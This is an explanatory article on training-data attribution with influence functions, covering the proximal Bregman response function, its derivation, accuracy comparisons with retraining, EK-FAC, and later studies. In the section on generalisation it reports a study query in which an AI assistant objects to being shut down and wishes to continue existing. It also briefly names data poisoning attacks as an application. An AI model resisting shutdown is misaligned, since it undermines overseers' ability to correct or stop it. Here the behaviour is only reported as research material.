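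Removing more of the data at once sharply increased the linearization error. The one-weight model from the previous section shows why. Its estimate leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − ε), which is about 1.01 when one example in a hundred is removed and 2 when half are. The warm-start gap also grew, since removing many examples can reshape the loss and change which minimum a cold start reaches.

Stronger damping reduced the solver error, because LiSSA converges faster, and the linearization error, because the parameters stay closer to θˢ, but it widened the proximity gap. Raising λ can therefore bring the influence estimate closer to the PBRF while moving the PBRF further from what warm-start retraining would produce.

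## The proximal Bregman response function

For each weight ε on the chosen example, the PBRF gives the parameters that minimise

P(θ, ε) = D(θ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The term −ε L(z, θ) takes weight away from the example, as in the ordinary response function, and the penalty on distance from θˢ is the one that damping implies. Only D(θ), which replaces the training loss, is new:

D(θ) = (1/N) Σ [ℓᵢ(yᵢ) − ℓᵢ(yᵢˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yᵢˢ)ᵀ(yᵢ − yᵢˢ)]

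Here yᵢ is the network's output on training example i with parameters θ, yᵢˢ is its output with the trained parameters θˢ, and ℓᵢ is the example's loss as a function of the output. Each bracket is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex loss at a new prediction and the linear extrapolation of that loss from the old prediction. The gap is never negative, because a convex function never falls below its tangent, and it is zero when the prediction has not changed.

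With squared error, ½(y − t)², the target t cancels and the bracket becomes ½(y − yˢ)². With cross-entropy, the target also cancels and the bracket becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Bae and colleagues note that, for both losses, minimising D amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the targets.

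D therefore penalises improvements too. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.8. If it rises to 0.9, the ordinary loss falls from 0.223 to 0.105, but the divergence rises from 0 to 0.044. If it instead falls to 0.7, the divergence rises to 0.026.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why θˢ is optimal at ε = 0 even if training stopped early. When ε = 0, only the divergence and the distance penalty remain in the objective, and neither can be negative. Both are zero at θˢ, so no other parameters can do better. This argument requires the loss to be convex in the network's outputs, but not in its parameters.

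Deleting an example corresponds to ε = 1/N. The example's loss then appears in D with weight 1/N and in the reweighting term with weight −1/N, so the two cancel. This leaves a constant push on the network's output for that example, in the direction that raises its loss. The PBRF balances this push against changes to the predictions on the other N − 1 examples and against movement of the parameters.

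### Deriving the influence formula

Let Aᵢ hold the derivatives of the outputs on example i with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule,

∇D(θ) = (1/N) Σ Aᵢᵀ[∇ℓᵢ(yᵢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yᵢˢ)]

At θˢ every bracket is zero. Differentiating again with the product rule gives two pieces for each example. Differentiating the bracket gives AᵢᵀBᵢAᵢ, where Bᵢ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Differentiating Aᵢ gives the network's own curvature, multiplied by the bracket, and this product vanishes at θˢ. So

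∇²D(θˢ) = (1/N) Σ AᵢᵀBᵢAᵢ = G

In the ordinary training loss, the network's curvature is instead multiplied by ∇ℓᵢ(yᵢˢ), which is zero only if the model fits the example perfectly. The Gauss-Newton Hessian therefore approximates the curvature of the training loss but exactly equals the curvature of D at θˢ.

The remaining steps follow the classical derivation. At the minimum for each small ε,

∇D(θ) − ε ∇L(z, θ) + λ(θ − θˢ) = 0

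Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε = 0 gives (G + λI) r_B′(0) = ∇L(z, θˢ), where r_B is the PBRF. The first-order estimate is therefore

r_B(ε) ≈ θˢ + (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ) ε

This is the damped Gauss-Newton influence estimate, and nothing in the derivation requires training to have converged.

The linearized PBRF leads to the same formula because its version of D is ½(θ − θˢ)ᵀG(θ − θˢ), whose gradient is G(θ − θˢ). Without the ½, the gradient would be twice as large and the formula would contain 2G + λI. Bae and colleagues omit the ½ from the quadratic loss but differentiate as though it were there, so their final formula is correct.

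Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, interpret the inverse matrix as shrinking movement in directions where a small step would strongly alter the model's predictions on the training data. An example therefore scores highly if reweighting it changes the behaviour of interest while changing little else. As λ grows, this correction fades, and the ranking comes to depend only on how similar the examples' gradients are.

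### A model stopped early

The one-weight model shows how much the PBRF can differ from retraining. As before, the model outputs θ for every input, and its 100 training targets have mean 1. This time training stops at θ = 0.5, short of the optimum at θ = 1.

Retraining to convergence without the target of 3 raises θ by 0.480, to 97/99. Almost all of this change comes from finishing the training, since θ would have risen by 0.5 with nothing removed.

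The PBRF gives a small change in the opposite direction. The divergence is ½(θ − 0.5)², and the gradient of the deleted example's loss is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. Without damping, minimizing the objective changes θ by −0.025/0.99 = −0.02525, and the influence estimate is −0.025. With damping λ = 1, the PBRF changes θ by −0.025/1.99 = −0.01256, and the influence estimate is −0.0125.

Another way to remove the drift is to train to convergence twice, with and without the example, and subtract the results. This gives −0.0202, which has the same sign as the PBRF but is about a fifth smaller in magnitude, because the example's gradient is only −2 at θ = 1.

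The PBRF and the difference between converged runs can also have opposite signs. Deleting an example with a target of 0.8 changes the PBRF by about −0.003, because at θ = 0.5 that example is still pulling the weight up. By θ = 1 it is pulling the weight down, so the difference between the two converged runs is +0.002. The PBRF describes an example's effect on the model at the point when training stopped, which may be the opposite of its effect on a fully trained model.

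### How well the estimates match

Bae and colleagues found that perceptron influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of only 0.032 with leave-one-out retraining, but 0.974 with the PBRF. They then compared five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. These are the correlations between the estimated change in test loss and the change under each procedure.

| Network | Pearson, cold start | Pearson, warm start | Pearson, PBRF | Spearman, cold start | Spearman, warm start | Spearman, PBRF |
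|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Influence estimates have clearly higher Pearson correlations with the PBRF than with retraining, and the lowest PBRF value is 0.81, for ResNet-20. The Spearman correlations vary more, and LeNet's 0.52 with the PBRF is no higher than AlexNet's with warm-start retraining. Pearson correlation can be high while Spearman is low if the estimate gets the large effects of a few deletions right but misorders the many small ones. Such an estimate would be good enough for finding the most influential examples but not for ranking the rest. The comparison leaves out the transformer, which had the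 largest linearization error.

If each correlation was computed from 20 deletions, the number Bae and colleagues used elsewhere, chance alone would typically produce values of around 0.23, positive or negative. Most of the retraining correlations are then hard to distinguish from zero, while the high PBRF correlations are well outside that range.

Part of the improvement probably comes from lower noise. Every example's divergence has zero gradient at θˢ, so the choice of training batch has almost no effect near the start of a PBRF run. In ordinary retraining, individual examples have non-zero gradients even when their average is zero, and random batches can move the parameters more than deleting one example does. Bae and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a tenth of its original value for the PBRF runs, which would reduce noise further.

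The choice of curvature matrix also affects how well influence estimates match the PBRF. On four datasets, perceptron estimates that used G had Spearman correlations of 0.91 to 0.94 with the PBRF, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for those that used the full Hessian. A drop like this is expected from the derivation, because G is the exact curvature of D at θˢ and the Hessian is not.

### The circularity objection

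These correlations show that the influence formula and its solver compute the PBRF fairly accurately, but they can't show that the PBRF is worth computing. The PBRF's objective and the influence estimate start from the same parameters and use the same damping and, at θˢ, the same curvature matrix, so their close agreement for a small ε follows mostly from calculus.

The two-weight model from the previous section illustrates the objection. The influence estimate didn't capture what the model had learned from its second example. The PBRF doesn't either, and it matches the influence estimate exactly, because the example's gradient is zero at the trained parameters. The PBRF measures the effect of raising the loss on an example the model has already learned, which is different from the effect of never training on it.

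Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF to check their estimates for large language models, but they acknowledge that they did not test how well it captures the training phenomena they care about. They expect influence functions to miss strongly nonlinear changes, such as the formation of complex circuits or global rearrangements of a model's internal representations.

The difference of two warm starts, which Bae and colleagues call two-stage retraining, provides more independent evidence because it uses the ordinary training loss without a proximity penalty. Here are its correlations with influence estimates on the four perceptron tasks, beside those for the PBRF. All the estimates used the full Hessian.

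| Dataset | Two-stage, Pearson | Two-stage, Spearman | PBRF, Pearson | PBRF, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Energy | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The two-stage correlations are lower on every dataset, but they are high enough to suggest that influence estimates are informative about further training in small networks. These correlations don't measure how well the estimates predict cold-start retraining, because both runs begin from a model already trained on the example.

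Bae and colleagues argue that the usual applications of influence functions, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples and designing data poisoning attacks (corrupting training data to change a model's behaviour), do not depend on exact retraining. They also argue that the PBRF is a better standard for developing algorithms, since earlier tests needed strong regularisation or unusually long training to make retraining comparable. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) follows this approach, taking the PBRF as its target when estimating the effect of removing a group of examples.

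To support the claim about mislabelled data, Bae and colleagues took a tenth of MNIST and gave 10 per cent of the training images random labels. They trained a perceptron, then ranked the images by how much removing each one affected its own loss. The top 20 per cent of images by PBRF score included over 80 per cent of the mislabelled ones, compared with about 20 per cent expected from a random selection of the same size. Influence functions performed similarly.

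This shows that the PBRF is useful for the task, but random checking is a weak baseline. In the one-weight model, ranking examples by self-influence or by training loss gives the same order, because both depend only on the squared error. A network's curvature can make the two rankings differ, and Koh and Liang found that self-influence beat training loss on spam emails. The MNIST test doesn't include this comparison, so it can't show how much the PBRF adds to looking for examples with high loss.

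The reply is persuasive for debugging, where a person inspects whatever the method flags and a wrong flag wastes only a little time. It is much less persuasive for paying data owners or for finding out whether a model would have shown some behaviour without certain data. Both uses concern a model that never saw the data, and cold-start retraining is much closer to that case.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested usefulness more directly. They trained GPT-2-style language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, to confirm that the models learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether those sentences had high influence scores. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. The scores also didn't account for the length of the (curvature-corrected) gradients, so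 the test is evidence about influence functions in general more than about the PBRF.

### What influence functions can still predict

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, compared influence estimates with ordinary training and examined five assumptions behind the estimates. They found ways to address four, including one that concerns TracIn, a related method that adds up the similarity between examples' gradients at checkpoints saved during training.

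| Assumption | Problem in deep networks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity makes the final parameters a function of ε | Network losses are not convex | An invertible Hessian is enough to guarantee a matching stationary point nearby |
| The Hessian is invertible | Many eigenvalues are close to zero | Hold the flat directions fixed |
| The path of training does not matter | Retraining may not reach the nearby stationary point | Differentiate through the training steps |
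| Training steps have additive effects (TracIn) | A change at one step alters the later steps | Include the effect on later steps |
| The final parameters change roughly in proportion to ε | Training runs with slightly different losses drift apart | None, except to limit the number of steps |

The PBRF derivation requires the loss to be convex only in the network's outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, and damping makes the curvature matrix G invertible. This weakens Schioppa and colleagues' objection that Bae and colleagues' analysis relies on convexity. Because G has no negative eigenvalues, the PBRF also avoids a problem that Schioppa and colleagues found in their ResNet, where the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue was about −5 and regularisation of around 0.0001 could not offset it.

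The drift between training runs is more serious. Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper bound on the distance between the two sets of parameters, and this bound grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over training. They also gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training a ResNet and the pretrained language model BERT. The distance did grow exponentially, in a fast phase followed by a slower one.

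To test how this affects predictions, they reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples. At each step they subtracted the loss in an otherwise identical run that kept the original example weights. This is close to two-stage retraining, and both runs used the same batch order so that random batches could not explain the difference in loss. For BERT, the loss differences correlated strongly with influence estimates after a few steps, but the correlation then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never as high, and it declined steadily.

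Subtracting the effect of longer training made influence functions work well for Bae and colleagues' small perceptrons, but not for BERT beyond a short period. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions predict the result of fine-tuning on a slightly changed loss for a limited number of steps. This is similar to the PBRF because both describe changes near the trained model, but practitioners can test a step limit with ordinary training.

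They also tried using this short-range accuracy to correct wrong predictions. For each error, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, relabelled them with the test example's correct label, and fine-tuned for up to 50 steps. On BERT, this worked much better than relabelling random examples that shared the wrong label. On the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2 per cent on average and took 6 per cent fewer steps.

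*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025), which Grosse also co-authored, offers a different justification for influence functions. It treats training as a random draw from a distribution of models, because the initial parameters and batch order vary between runs. Under assumptions that do not include convexity, it proves that influence functions are a limit of unrolled differentiation, which computes an example's effect by differentiating through the steps of training.

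This need not contradict the fading that Schioppa and colleagues observed. Two training runs can produce very different models even when deleting an example barely shifts the distribution of models that training could produce. If influence functions mainly describe that shift, a fair test would train many models with and without each example and compare the two groups, which would take much more compute than retraining once per deletion.

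## Effect on later research, including Anthropic's 2023 study

In 2023 Juhan Bae and Roger Grosse, who had co-written the 2022 paper, worked with researchers at Anthropic to compute influence functions for language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work had 300 million.

Grosse and colleagues used the damped Gauss-Newton formula to estimate the PBRF. They tested their estimates against the PBRF instead of retraining because they considered retraining too computationally demanding and, following the 2022 paper, a poor match for what influence functions compute.

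Anthropic's 2023 study estimated how much the log-probability of a given text would rise if the training set contained one more copy of a given sequence. To first order, removing a copy would have the equal and opposite effect. An influence of 1 means that the extra copy would multiply the text's probability by about 2.7. Influences above 0.1 were rare, which suggests that the model learned each text from many sequences together.

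### How EK-FAC reduces the cost

LiSSA has to run separately for every query (a text whose origins someone wants to trace). EK-FAC, which other researchers had developed to speed up training, approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian G once, and each query then takes only a few matrix multiplications.

EK-FAC first ignores interactions between layers, which splits G into one block per layer. These blocks are still too large to invert. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries.

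To shrink the blocks further, EK-FAC uses the fact that the gradient for a weight is the product of the input that the weight multiplies and the gradient at the output it feeds. An older method, K-FAC, assumes that these two numbers vary independently, so it can replace the block with the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. One describes how the inputs vary together, and the other describes the output gradients. In the example layer, these matrices have 1 million and 16 million entries, and inverting both is enough to invert the whole block.

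K-FAC's independence assumption can give the wrong curvature. Suppose a weight's input is 1 and its output gradient is 0 on half the examples, and the reverse is true on the other half. The product is always 0, so the true curvature is 0. K-FAC multiplies the two average squares, ½ and ½, and gets ¼. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one from the actual products, which gives 0 here. Damping then adds λ to each measured value.

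Grosse and colleagues made further compromises to scale to a model with 52 billion parameters. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. For the largest model, they also split each layer's two small matrices into blocks. They set the damping to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue. This halves the estimated response in directions with a tenth of the average curvature and reduces it further in flatter directions.

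EK-FAC does not reduce the computation needed to get a gradient for every training sequence, which for a full corpus would take as much computation as the original training. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory and could share one pass over the training data. They searched at least 10 million sequences this way, only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some of the most influential ones.

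### Testing the estimates

In their tests on small networks, Grosse and colleagues used perceptrons on Concrete, Energy, MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each network, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples on the loss for a test example, then correlated these estimates with the results of optimising the PBRF objective directly. They averaged the correlations over 10 test examples. They compared EK-FAC with LiSSA and with the dot product of the training and test gradients, which ignores curvature.

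EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did on every task, and both did better than the dot product. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. But LiSSA ran for only as many steps as there were data points, so it may not have reached its best accuracy on the smallest datasets.

The same pattern held for a language model with 810 million parameters, although Grosse and colleagues had to approximate the PBRF for this model, using many optimisation steps. The search results also differed: for a query about how economists measure inflation, 36 of the 50 most influential sequences under EK-FAC contained one of the query's key terms, compared with 10 of 50 under the dot product.

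Anthropic's researchers ran this test only on their smallest model, so the accuracy of the estimates for the three larger models, with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters, is an extrapolation.

### Findings about generalisation

For larger models, the most influential training sequences were related to the query in meaning rather than in wording. In one query, an AI assistant objects to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential sequences included a news report about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, learns that its crew must leave, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

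The other main finding was that influence depended on word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various training sentences would help a model complete it with the name. Sentences that gave the office before the name had high influence, even when reworded, but those that gave the name first had much less. Deleting the office from the name-first sentences made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone.

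Anthropic's 2023 study suggests an explanation based on how a transformer processes text. The lower layers represent words the model has already read, and the upper layers form the prediction of the next word. Training on a sentence that begins with Pfaff's name changes how the lower layers represent Pfaff, but does little to help the upper layers predict the name.

The untested link between the PBRF and real training matters most for the word-order result. A low influence score means only that a small change around the trained parameters would not transfer the fact from one word order to the other. Grosse and colleagues point out that a model might still learn to make this transfer through nonlinear changes during training.

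### Keeping the PBRF or predicting retraining

*Groups Don't Move as One* (October 2026) kept the PBRF as its standard of accuracy and aimed to improve the usual estimate of the effect of removing a group of examples. That estimate adds up the individual influences, which can hide large effects that cancel each other, and it ignores how the curvature changes when the group's losses are removed. The study's method sorts the group into clusters, then reweights each cluster's contribution using an approximation that includes this change in curvature.

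In the one-weight model, including the group's curvature restores exactly the factor 1/(1 − ε) that the usual estimate leaves out. In a network the correction is only approximate, but the corrected estimate predicted the PBRF's loss changes better than the plain sum did for logistic regression, a perceptron and a ResNet. A comparison with the PBRF can't show whether it also predicts retraining better.

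Bae and Grosse returned to predicting retraining in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method called SOURCE. They argue that influence functions cannot account for when an example appeared in training, how the optimiser behaves, or training in several stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

Unrolled differentiation can account for all of these. Let rₜ be the derivative of the parameters after t steps with respect to the weight ε taken away from an example. For gradient descent with learning rate η,

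rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ + η ∇L(z, θₜ)

Here Hₜ is the Hessian at step t. The first term carries forward the example's earlier effects, and the second adds its direct effect on that step. An exact calculation needs information from every step, which takes too much memory for a large model. SOURCE divides training into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically stable within each one. This allowed SOURCE to use just six saved checkpoints.

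In the two-weight model, suppose training stops when the second weight, b, has risen from 0 to 0.9. Retraining without the second example would leave b at 0, a fall of 0.9. The influence estimate predicts a fall of 0.1, and unrolled differentiation with small steps predicts 0.23. Unrolling does better because it includes the earlier steps, when the example's gradient was large. But it is a first-order estimate based on slightly reducing the example's weight. If training continues to convergence, its prediction falls to zero as well.

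The SOURCE paper reports that the method predicts retraining better than existing techniques, especially for models that have not converged or that train in several stages. The paper measures this with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The evaluator retrains the model on many random subsets of the data, usually several times each, and averages the outputs for each subset. The attribution method predicts each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. Each subset leaves out many examples, so the effects are much easier to detect than that of a single deletion.

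*MAGIC*, a 2025 paper by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, uses unrolling to predict how deleting training data would change the result of one particular training run, with the initial parameters and data order held fixed. This removes the random variation that made earlier comparisons with retraining hard to interpret. But to learn what models trained on a dataset are usually like, a researcher would need to repeat the analysis over several runs. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC and SOURCE out of their comparison because the methods are hard to scale to many queries.

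### Attribution over many training runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution should predict how a deletion changes the whole distribution of models that training can produce. They describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". For example, if test loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs and deleting a training point shifts the average loss by 0.0001, it would take about 80,000 runs with the point and 80,000 without it for the shift to be twice its standard error. A low correlation based on one retraining per deletion is therefore weak evidence of how well a method predicts the average effect.

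The distribution can also change while its average stays nearly the same. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another barely moved the average but made predictions vary much more between runs. A method that ranks examples only by their effect on the average prediction would rank the second point low.

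Influence functions can be derived from the recursion for unrolled differentiation. If training settles at a local minimum, rₜ stops changing when Hr = ∇L(z, θ). Solving for r gives the ordinary influence formula, r = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). This argument holds even if the loss has many minima, because it only concerns the one that a given run reaches. Applying the formula to each of many trained models gives an approximate sample of the models that training without the example would produce.

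The full proof allows for random batches and for flat directions, which leave H without an ordinary inverse. It requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, fast enough convergence to a minimum, and an example whose gradient has no component in the flat directions. Even then, unrolling can leave an effect in the flat directions that influence functions omit. This effect was tiny in a test on the Concrete dataset, where the two methods' predictions correlated at about 0.9 late in training.

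Unlike the PBRF, then, this argument still needs training to converge, but it keeps retraining as the target.

### Does a better curvature estimate help?

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate approximations of the curvature generally went with higher LDS, even though the 2022 paper had found that solver error was a minor part of the mismatch with retraining. They trained small perceptrons on 1,797 images of digits and computed influence with five versions of the curvature matrix, from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. To measure LDS, they retrained about 5,000 times per setting.

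They also measured how much each successive approximation between the exact Hessian and K-FAC contributed to the total drop in linear datamodeling score (LDS) for an eight-layer network.

| Approximation | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with G | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignore interactions between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Replace each block with EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
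| Replace EK-FAC with K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Using G after 10 epochs lowers LDS substantially, although G gave better results than the full Hessian in the 2022 paper. These findings are compatible because the 2022 comparison used the PBRF as its target, while LDS uses retraining. G suits the PBRF at any stage of training, but it approximates the curvature of the training loss poorly while the model still fits many examples badly.

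The findings on solver error are also compatible. Bae et al. measured the error of long runs of LiSSA, a solver Hong et al. did not test. Bae et al. measured distances between network outputs, while Hong et al. used LDS, which measures whether a method ranks the subsets correctly. Extra training can change a network's outputs a lot without changing the ranking, if the change is about the same whichever examples are missing. Solver error can be a small part of the total distance and still change the ranking, if it varies from one example to another.

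It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. Hong and colleagues discarded directions with very small eigenvalues instead of using damping. Damping makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in small eigenvalues, so the methods might differ less in practice. Sindlinger and colleagues found that EK-FAC's correction did not clearly improve attribution in their work with language models, and they used K-FAC instead.

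### A controlled test on language models

In their November 2026 experiments, Sindlinger and colleagues compared models trained with and without the sentences containing a target pattern or fact, using 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of training text. To test the influence scores, they kept only the questions that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong.

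The grammatical patterns included reflexives ("the boy hurt himself") and words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative. Filtering lowered the largest model's accuracy on the words that need a negative from 86 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. For facts, removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, so the models could often answer without them.

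Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence by subtracting its influence on an incorrect version of the test sentence from its influence on the correct one. They then measured what share of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the target. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, reaching 86 per cent for sentences such as "there are few cars" but only 30 per cent for reflexives. No method exceeded 35 per cent for facts. The plain gradient comparison was consistently the weakest.

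BM25, a standard keyword search, found reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on one other pattern, but did worse than that method on the remaining two patterns and on facts. For reflexives and negative-dependent words, influence functions also needed a comparison with an incorrect sentence, which people don't normally have when explaining a model's output.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "himself" fits after "the boy hurt". For facts, in the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two entities involved, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both.

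A model may learn a pattern partly from related text, so a low share of target sentences doesn't always mean the method failed. Retraining without the highest-scoring related sentences would help separate real influence from error. Sindlinger and colleagues removed only sentences chosen by their filters and trained with a single random seed, so they can't distinguish the two from their results.
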